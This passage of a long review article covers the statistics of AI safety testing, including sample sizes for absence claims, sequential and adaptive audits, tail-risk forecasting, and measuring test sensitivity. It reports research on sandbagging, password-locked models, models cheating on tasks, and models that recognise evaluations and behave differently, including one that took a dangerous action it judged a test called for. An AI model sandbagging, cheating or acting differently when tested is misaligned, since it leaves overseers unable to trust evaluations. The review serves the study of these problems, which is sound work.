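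Trials also have to resemble real use. A clean run on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate on a different set, unless something connects the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do. The comparison doesn't show how well they represent real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They find that the number of tests needed depends on how the environments in the family differ.

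Testing on real conversations removes much, but not all, of this problem. Before examining how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, the same as the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 clean ones. They found no new kind, and their forecasts of known misbehaviour were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Their forecast for calculator hacking was much further off, mostly because the simulation differed from the real product, not because there were too few trials. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. A rule-of-three bound accounts only for chance in which conversations are sampled, so a developer who reports one for simulated conversations is leaving out an uncertainty that may be larger.

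### Testing a claim of absence

Requiring zero failures can reject a model that is safe enough. If testers will tolerate a failure rate below 1% and a model's true rate is 0.1%, the model still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and running more trials.

The hypothesis test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use is *one-sided*: the tester assumes that the failure rate is at or above the threshold until the results make that implausible. The procedure has three steps:

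1. Choose the threshold, here 1%, and the acceptable chance of passing a model that is at or above it, here 5%.
2. Before testing, choose the number of trials and the number of failures to allow, so that a model exactly at the threshold would do this well no more than 5% of the time.
3. Run all the trials, and claim absence only if the number of failures is within the allowance.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% rate passes |
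|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

All three versions are equally likely to reject a model with a 1% failure rate, but the longer ones are less likely to reject a good model. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had used too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

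They also adjust for testing several capabilities, since every extra test is another chance of a false all-clear. For ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false all-clear by ten, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 528 for each capability. A developer needs this correction if it will act on each all-clear separately, for instance by dropping a particular safeguard. A developer who will release the model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need the correction, because a model with any of the capabilities has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

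### Stopping early

Running a fixed number of trials can be wasteful. If a model fails five times in the first 50 of 628 planned trials, running the rest adds little. But a tester who stops whenever the results look good can pass almost any model. For example, if a developer needs 299 clean trials in a row and restarts the count after every failure, a model with a 1% failure rate will eventually pass, after about 1,900 trials on average. A report that mentions only the last 299 trials will look sound.

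The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets testers stop early without this problem. The tester picks two failure rates to tell apart, say 1% for a dangerous model and 0.1% for an acceptable one, and keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. A failure is ten times as likely from the dangerous model, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 10. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the tester declares the model dangerous if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and acceptable if it falls to about 0.053 (0.05/0.95). The tester continues testing while the ratio is between those limits.

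With no failures, the ratio reaches the lower limit after 326 trials. One failure adds about 254 clean trials to the requirement. If two failures occur within the first 185 trials, the test ends and the model is rejected. If the model's true failure rate is 0.1%, the test takes a little over 400 trials on average, about a third fewer than the 628 needed for a fixed test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. However, an acceptable model may need over 800 trials if it happens to fail early. The simplest test, 299 trials with no failures allowed, is still shorter because it makes no allowance for an acceptable model failing a trial by chance.

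Wald's test lets testers decide when to stop, but in practice they also change what they test. A red-teamer who notices that a model is weak on chemistry questions, for example, has good reason to ask more of them. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extend the likelihood ratio to cover this by treating an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and, before each trial, picks a kind of question and bets that the system will do worse on that kind than it should.

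Suppose the system is supposed to be right at least 90% of the time on every kind of question, and an auditor who starts with 1 unit of money bets that it is right only 60% of the time on chemistry. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the system is right 90% of the time, the bet breaks even on average, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The same is true of any bet set up this way, so no strategy for choosing questions or deciding when to stop can make money on average against a system that meets the standard. The chance that the auditor ever reaches 20 units against such a system is therefore at most 1 in 20. An auditor who does reach 20, which happens if the first three answers are wrong, can report a failure with 95% confidence.

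Clearing a system this way is harder. Zhou and colleagues also test the claim that the auditor will find a weakness within some budget of trials. They prove that no valid procedure can usefully reject this claim before the budget is spent, because an auditor who keeps learning might find the weakness on the next trial. So an audit can end early only by finding the system unsafe. Passing shows only that this particular auditor didn't find a weakness. In experiments with planted weaknesses, auditors who spread their questions evenly over known groups often passed flawed systems, while an auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it in 15 to 25 questions.

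These small numbers depend on the weaknesses being large. Zhou and colleagues looked only for groups making up at least 5% of all inputs. In their test on real data, a system that extracted social information from clinical notes agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% on its worst category. Betting can find a weakness like that quickly, but a failure that happens once in a million conversations would take far more trials to find.

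### Failures too rare to sample directly

Kaur says the boundary would move if someone found a way to elicit rare failures with far fewer trials than their rarity implies. For some failures this now seems possible. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first asked five small open models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it was asked each one once and always chose its most probable next word. Over 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

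To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also uses a second model to judge which answers are harmful, so that model's mistakes affect the estimates.

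A precise estimate for one question may not hold even for a rewording of it. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword questions without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers, the chance of such an answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Thousands of clean samples of the original wording would not have revealed this.

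Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied answers that run on far too long or get stuck repeating themselves. Their method keeps the prompts that produced the worst answers, say the worst tenth, and searches near them for prompts that do even worse. Three such stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, though each stage only has to estimate a probability of 1 in 10. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's weights. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates change substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues say the estimates are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for predicting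 how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

The staged method works because near misses can guide the search. For example, an answer can be somewhat too long before it is catastrophically long. If a danger gave no sign until it appeared in full, the search would have no near misses to guide it.

### Extrapolating to deployment

Jones and colleagues also rely on near misses. Their method tries to predict the worst query among many thousands from a test of a few hundred, even when no query in the test has produced a failure. It works as follows:

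1. For each test query, estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. This can be tiny without being zero.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 0.1% and the tenth highest for the top 1%.
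4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it. The line's value at the top 0.001% is the forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions, though not all, is close to straight on this scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they more often overestimated the risk, which is the safer error. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve was too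 low 72% of the time.

Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the rest must have been very far off. Many of the probabilities were so small that these errors made little practical difference. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence, such as a specific recipe for chlorine gas, because measuring the chance of any useful answer takes a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases there, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

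The largest deployments in these experiments were about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending the line over six orders of magnitude. The researchers say this takes only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it doesn't work.

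Later work has improved the inputs to the forecast. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of one exact sentence, and predicted the worst cases among unseen questions well. But they used 30% of their questions to predict the other 70%, so they barely extrapolated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual probabilities that the method could use.

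*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the method did badly. The test used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to forecast the highest chance, across prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, 250 prompts were used to predict the highest chance among 2,050 others, an extrapolation of less than a factor of ten, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

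Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits what Jones and colleagues found. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, because it always makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to ordinary attacks gave no information about the optimised ones. If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can do better.

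The researchers trained models so that the forecast from a small test would match the worst results in a larger one, instead of changing the forecasting method. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold and made the password much harder to extract. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The training data also included the optimised attacks, so a developer would need to already have examples of the rare kind of input.

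## How often do tests of AI systems miss what they look for?

Most tests of AI systems have no published measurement of their sensitivity, though it is simple to measure in principle. Testers mix systems known to have the hazard, called positive controls, with harmless ones and give them all to people who don't know which is which. The share of positive controls these people miss estimates 1 − s, and the share of harmless systems they flag estimates the false alarm rate, f.

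Sometimes a positive control already exists. For example, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 could serve as one for a new test of sycophancy. For hidden capabilities, researchers usually have to build one. They commonly train a *password-locked* model, which does badly at some task unless the prompt contains a particular string. The model behaves like one that is sandbagging until researchers enter the password, which lets them confirm that it still has the ability.

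Measuring a test's sensitivity takes more than a handful of positive controls. A test has to catch 59 out of 59 to show, with 95% confidence, that its sensitivity is above 0.95. Measuring a sensitivity near 0.70 to within ten percentage points takes about 80 controls. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a sandbagging game with four positive controls, two of them in a practice round.

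### The sandbagging auditing game

The game's rules still show what a fair measurement needs. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given its password, so that nobody could mistake a lost ability for a hidden one. Each harmless model had to score within 5 points of the model it came from. The testers knew nothing about how the other team had made the models. They could not compare the models under test with one another, because a real evaluator often has only one model to judge. They did have a small model that they knew to be harmless.

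The testers gave a probability that each of the five models was sandbagging, first after 160 person-hours without training the models, and again after 80 more in which they could train them. They got no feedback on their first estimates before giving the second.

| Model | What it really was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | Cleared (25%) | Flagged (96%) |
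| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | Flagged (93%) | Cleared (49%) |
| Baobab | Harmless | Flagged (92%) | Flagged (92%) |
| Maple | Harmless | Flagged (91%) | Cleared (49%) |
| Yew | Harmless | Flagged (95%) | Flagged (95%) |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In each phase they caught a different one of the two sandbagging models. After the first phase they reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

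In the second phase, half of the sandbagging models and a third of the harmless ones got a clean verdict. By Bayes' rule, a clean verdict would therefore multiply the odds that a model is sandbagging by 1.5, making it more suspect. That number is too unreliable to use, since it comes from five models and one testing team. When a test catches one control out of two, its true sensitivity could be anything from about 1% to 99%. Even if such a test had no false alarms, a clean result would move the developer in the running example from a belief of 0.20 to somewhere between 0.003 and 0.198.

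In the practice round, the same kind of team had 40 person-hours to test five simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms on the three controls. When the models changed, all three controls were falsely flagged. A measured rate therefore depends on both the test and the controls, and it may not carry over to the next model.

Some of the false alarms came from the testers' expectations. Yew was a copy of their harmless reference model, padded to look bigger. Because it looked bigger, they expected it to do better, and when it didn't, they took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. The scoring may also have contributed to the false alarms. Taylor and colleagues think the testers probably exaggerated their probabilities because an outright win required at least 90% confidence in every sandbagging model.

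### What one correct answer recovered

In the second phase, the testers did better with Cedar because they trained it. For each task they tried, they took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the model on it many times, and kept the version that improved most. This raised Cedar's scores above those it achieved with its password. The testers ran out of time before they could try this on hacking challenges, the only tasks on which Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

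That is more than Oak was hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Training evidently did more than remove the sandbagging, and it had the same effect on harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the testers still believed it was sandbagging. Most models played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly after training, but the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the game it had seen.

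Harmless models improve with demonstrations because few models show everything they can do when simply asked. A demonstration can bring out an ability that the model was hiding or one that nobody had prompted well. A tester who wants to catch sandbagging has to tell these apart, which the game suggests is very hard. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly doesn't need to, because a model that can carry out the attack after light training has the capability, whatever the reason it failed before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on the task before relying on its score, instead of trying to work out whether it was sandbagging.

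The method has to use the right task, though. Training Cedar on one kind of problem usually improved its scores on others, but training Oak on other tasks barely improved its hacking score. Another technique, training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, recovered nothing from either, although earlier researchers had used it successfully on locked models.

### Later attempts to detect or undo sandbagging

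*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes the result on training look less secure. The researchers compared several methods, mostly on four open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They told Qwen3-32B to answer badly, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell to 27%. Ordinary training on correct answers raised the score to an average of 64%, with a spread of 19 points across five runs. An evaluator who had done only one run might have seen a full recovery or very little.

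The same training did worse on two password-locked models, with average scores of only 28% and 18%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, produced scores of 58% and 51%. In the auditing game, prompting had been unreliable and training had worked every time. The models and the training differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody can yet rank these methods without specifying the kind of sandbagging.

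Niyigaba and colleagues also propose their own method. They identify the attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms. Then they train small adjustments to those heads only. On Qwen3-32B this recovered 70%, with a spread of about one point. On the password-locked models it reached about 52% on both, which is far better than ordinary training and roughly what five examples in the prompt achieved without any training.

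*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports success on eleven password-locked models with another method that works on internal activity. The method needs only about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged answers, though it reached its limit on a harder kind of lock. The researchers get a locked model's honest answers by entering the password. But an evaluator with an unfamiliar model has no password, and can't be sure that any of the model's answers show its full ability.

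Less demanding methods use only the model's answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrowed one from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers will do about as well as chance. Someone who does much worse must know the right answers to avoid them. Cacioli told three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. The score did not fall significantly below the 10% expected by chance in any of the twelve combinations of model and subject.

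Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, obeyed it by favouring options E and F, regardless of their content. Cacioli then changed the order of the options in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). The model kept to the same letter on 37% of questions, which fell short of the 50% required by the main test planned in advance. But it still chose E about half the time overall, and it scored 72% when E was correct and 4% when A was. An evaluator could spot that pattern with little effort. However, it appeared in only one of the three models, nobody knows how often harmless models would show it, and Cacioli expects it to be less useful against more sophisticated models.

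Researchers are building more controls. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 sandbagging models, fewer than the 59 needed for a strong claim. These models provide much less evidence about sensitivity than 48 independent controls would. They come from three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four ways of making them underperform. Most of the 48 repeat another model's recipe with a different random seed, and the main experiments use questions from a single science test.

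### Models that suspect a test

All of these controls underperform because they were built or prompted to. A capable model might instead recognise a test and decide for itself what to do, and 2026 models often recognise tests.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives one measure of this, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An automated investigator studied the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The card doesn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much, so readers can't correct the results for this effect.

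Tests can miss bad behaviour if models behave better when they think they are being tested, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that they could cheat on. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative.

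Still, it shows how a control can mislead. Suppose a tester runs the task eight times and raises an alarm if the model cheats at all. Results from Fable 5.1, a closely related model, suggest that cheating rates hardly depend on whether the model knows it is in a test. If the model cheats in 34% of runs, eight independent runs would catch it 96% of the time. But if it cheats in only 7% of runs because it recognises the test, they would catch it 44% of the time. The tester would then greatly overestimate the test's sensitivity, despite having measured it carefully on Fable 5.1.

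OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a test and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

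The results seem to have depended on what the model guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to heed warnings, it did so 61% of the time. When it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it heeded them only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told models outright that they were being evaluated, which changed little, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the experiment makes it hard to believe that any single correction for test awareness would work.

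The results of *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, fell between the two. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Overall, though, awareness of being tested had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, concluded that the test probably called for the dangerous action, and took it.

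Counting the times a model mentions a test may also miss much of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that they barely agreed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on knowledge about evaluations may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions being tested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic conceded in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

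Developers can at least find out which of their tests models most easily recognise as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for this that works with many existing benchmarks. More realistic tests should help, though newer models may recognise tests that earlier models did not.

### Why controls make a test look better than it is

Sensitivity measured on controls therefore probably overstates how often a test would detect hidden capabilities, partly because of how the controls are selected. Researchers can only use a control if they can prove that the hazard is there, which in practice means they have a way to bring it out. So the sample excludes hazards that nobody knows how to bring out, which are the ones a test is most likely to miss.

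Controls are also often too easy. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that when almost any method can unlock a model, success is better evidence that the lock is weak than that the method is strong. Password-locked models have this problem, since prompting or a little training has unlocked many of them. Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about their own good results, because a model that sandbags for its own reasons might adapt to attempts to stop it. Such a model could also be easier to catch if it had to reason in writing about when to underperform.

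Test awareness can cause misses that most controls don't reproduce. Suppose the developer in the running example measures a sensitivity of 0.70 on controls that behave the same whether or not they are being tested, but 30% of real models with the capability would recognise the test and successfully hide the capability. The true sensitivity is then 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, and one clean result lowers the belief that the model has the capability only from 0.20 to 0.11. Because these misses are persistent, repeating the test could never lower that belief below 0.070, the value the developer had calculated after one clean result by assuming a sensitivity of 0.70. The 30% is invented, and there is currently no good way to estimate the real figure, because a model that successfully hides the capability looks exactly like one without it.

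A test's sensitivity to misbehaviour is less predictable. If models behave worse in tests than in real use, as OpenAI's did, a test may catch more misbehaviour than expected from its controls, but also raise more false alarms.

### Can a test ever set an upper bound?

Some researchers conclude that no capability test can show what a model is unable to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest case for this view, arguing that a model's failure in a test proves little because testers have no principled way to know whether they have brought out its best performance. For example, when researchers first tested GPT-4 Turbo on a cybersecurity benchmark, it exploited only 5% of one type of memory flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better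 procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Training the model before the test doesn't remove this objection, because training needs examples of success, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human has thought of. A model might also pick up a missing skill from material it reads during a task, so failing at every component of an attack today doesn't guarantee that it would fail at the whole attack.

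Their paper allows an exception when the danger is misuse by people. Testers then don't have to find the model's true limit, only get more out of it than any attacker could. They may have advantages, such as a version without safety training and the ability to train it further, while the public can only send it monitored requests. Testers lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 fell short of this standard even so. A state with a large budget might also outdo any tester.

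The same two researchers had already set out what a claim of absence would have to rest on. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions:

- The testers have considered every route to harm that matters.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one, so the test task can't be just one of several ways to do the damage.
- The testers have brought out as much ability as the threat in question would.

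They think developers could in principle justify all three assumptions for misuse, but see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own. They propose that regulators make developers publish and defend these assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the defence is inadequate.

The best reply to the sceptics is that a developer can make a limited claim instead of an absolute one. It might report that a model never completed an attack in 299 independent attempts, after training on worked examples and with a stated budget of computing and tools. It might add that, in a blind trial, the same procedure revealed the capability in all 59 varied controls. If the real danger were no harder to find than the controls, the test's sensitivity would be at least 0.95 (with 95% confidence), and the belief in the running example would fall from 0.20 to about 0.012 or lower.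 The claim would cover only attackers whose methods were no better than the testers', and it would become out of date as outsiders' tools improved.

This is a limit on what certain people can do with the model, and the sceptics are right that it isn't an upper bound on what the model itself can do. But it may be what the release decision needs if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The weak point is the condition about the controls. That condition is reasonable for a model that only needs better prompting. If a model recognises tests and has a reason to fail them, though, the condition assumes that the problem the controls were meant to measure doesn't exist.

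## When is the evidence good enough to release a system?

A developer with a set of clean results has two possible mistakes to weigh. In the running example, holding back a safe model costs 1 and releasing a dangerous one costs L, which is 100. Releasing a safe model and holding back a dangerous one cost nothing. If b is the probability that the model can carry out the attack, releasing it has an *expected cost* (each cost times its probability) of bL, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − b. Releasing is cheaper when bL is less than 1 − b, which rearranges to

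b < 1/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *release threshold*. If the loss ratio is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the developer should release the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is lower than that.

The odds of danger must be below 1/L. Kaur uses this threshold to work out how strong the clean evidence must be. The developer must lower the odds from 0.25 to 0.01, a 25-fold fall. Two independent clean tests lower them only 11-fold, but three lower them 37-fold, to a belief of 0.0067, which is enough. The regulator in Kaur's example has the same loss ratio but starts from even odds, so the odds must fall 100-fold, which would take a fourth clean test.

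| Loss ratio | Release threshold | Independent clean tests needed | Clean tests needed if 20% of dangerous systems are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 3 | No number is enough |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 5 | No number is enough |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 7 | No number is enough |

If the loss ratio is ten times larger, only about two more independent tests are needed. But if the test can't detect 20% of dangerous systems, repeating it never brings the odds of danger below 0.05, so repetition can justify release only when the loss ratio is below 20.

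The developer then needs to do something other than repeat the test. One option is a different kind of test, which would have to find at least 80% of the dangerous systems that the old one cannot detect to bring the odds from 0.05 to 0.01. Another is a safeguard that prevents more than 80% of the harm a dangerous model would do, which lowers the loss ratio from 100 to below 20. The developer would then depend on the safeguard working, and would have to account for the burden on ordinary users, for instance when it blocks harmless requests.

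### What a test is worth

The *value of information* from a test is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss from the decision. A test that can't change the decision has no value by this measure, however accurate it is.

Before any testing, releasing the model in the running example has an expected loss of 20 and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.80, so the developer holds it back. Now suppose the developer can run a package of independent tests for free.

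| Tests in the package | Expected cost of releasing if all are clean | Best policy after a clean package | Value of the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | Hold back | 0 |
| 2 | 1.80 | Hold back | 0 |
| 3 | 0.54 | Release | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.16 | Release | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.05 | Release | 0.75 |

The figure of 0.54 is the probability that the model is dangerous and passes all three tests (0.20 × 0.3³ = 0.0054), multiplied by the loss of 100. Holding the model back has an expected loss of 0.80, so the package saves 0.26. A package of one or two tests saves nothing, because the probability of danger stays above the release threshold even if every result is clean, and the developer holds the model back whatever the results. A perfect test would save 0.80, and five ordinary tests would save most of that.

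Running a real test involves some loss, such as delay, so a test is worth running only if its *value of information* exceeds that loss. Doctors have made this comparison for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. If the loss from each of the developer's tests is 0.05, a twentieth of the loss from a needless delay, one more test is worth running only when the developer's probability of danger is between 0.0007 and 0.031. At 0.20 per test, a single test isn't worth running but a series of five is, so a developer who considered only the next test would never run the first.

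The medical thresholds assume a test with a fixed sensitivity. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* points out that many tests produce a score instead, and that the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Doctors who ignore this will test too little. AI evaluators also often choose a cut-off, such as how many successful attacks count as a capability, so the same bias could affect them.

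A test can also be worthless because nobody acts on it in time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation helps a company only through the repairs it makes in response to the results. In the deployment it examines, findings arrived every two weeks, but the company changed the production system only three times in five months. This suggests that the company had enough information but made too few repairs, although it could instead have bundled many fixes into each release. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decision depends on an evaluation before they build it.

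### Three rules for stopping

Pest managers have to decide when to stop searching and declare a pest gone. Many use a rule of thumb, such as two years without a sighting. Those who calculate the probability that the pest is gone can instead stop at a **fixed level of confidence**, typically 95% or 99%. Ramsey and colleagues think the main advantage of a fixed level is that it makes the required certainty clear to everyone. At 95%, about one in 20 similar declarations would be wrong. The main weakness is that the level is arbitrary. A 95% level also implies a loss ratio of 19, and a 99% level implies a ratio of 99, even if nobody has considered the losses.

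Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Optimal eradication*, instead proposed stopping at the **lowest net expected cost**. They choose the number of surveys that minimizes the cost of further surveys plus the expected damage if the pest has survived. In the running example, where each test costs 0.05 and testing ends as soon as one finds the hazard, the rules give different answers.

| Rule | Clean tests before release | Expected cost, including testing |
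|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | 2 | 1.89 |
| 99% confidence | 3 | 0.67 |
| Lowest net expected cost | 5 | 0.26 |

Holding the model back without any testing costs 0.80, which is less than the cost of following the 95% rule. The lowest-cost rule uses five tests, even though three are enough to reach the release threshold. Below that threshold, releasing the model is better than holding it back for good, but testing again may be better than either. After three clean tests, releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.67. Another test would cost 0.05 and reduce that expected cost by 70%.

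Minimising cost doesn't always mean more caution. In *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator?*, Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues (2014) estimated that 11 foxes remained on Phillip Island, Australia, in June 2012. Based on their estimate of what a premature declaration would cost, they calculated that managers should declare success after three years without detecting a fox, when the probability that the foxes were gone would be only 0.69.

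The two rules can also give the same answer. Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017), in *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, applied both rules to two sites in Tokyo. Expected cost was lowest 33 months after treatment began at one site and 36 months at the other, exactly when the probability of eradication reached 95%. Waiting for 99% took another five or six months and raised the expected cost to 24% above the minimum at the first site and 21% at the second. They still recommended waiting for 99%, because monitoring was cheap and they didn't trust their estimate of what an escape would cost.

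New Zealand has the most experience with a fixed threshold. Managers there divide the country into zones and declare each one free of bovine tuberculosis in wildlife once the probability that it is free passes 95%. They and their funders chose that figure subjectively. According to *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand*, the cheapest threshold is lower where surveillance is expensive and higher where treating a zone again would be expensive. By 2018, managers had declared 174 zones free. If 5% of those declarations had been wrong, the disease should have reappeared in 5 to 10 zones by then, but it had reappeared in none. One reason is that managers had often done far more surveillance than the rule required. They had also capped the starting probability at 0.90, even when their model predicted certain success.

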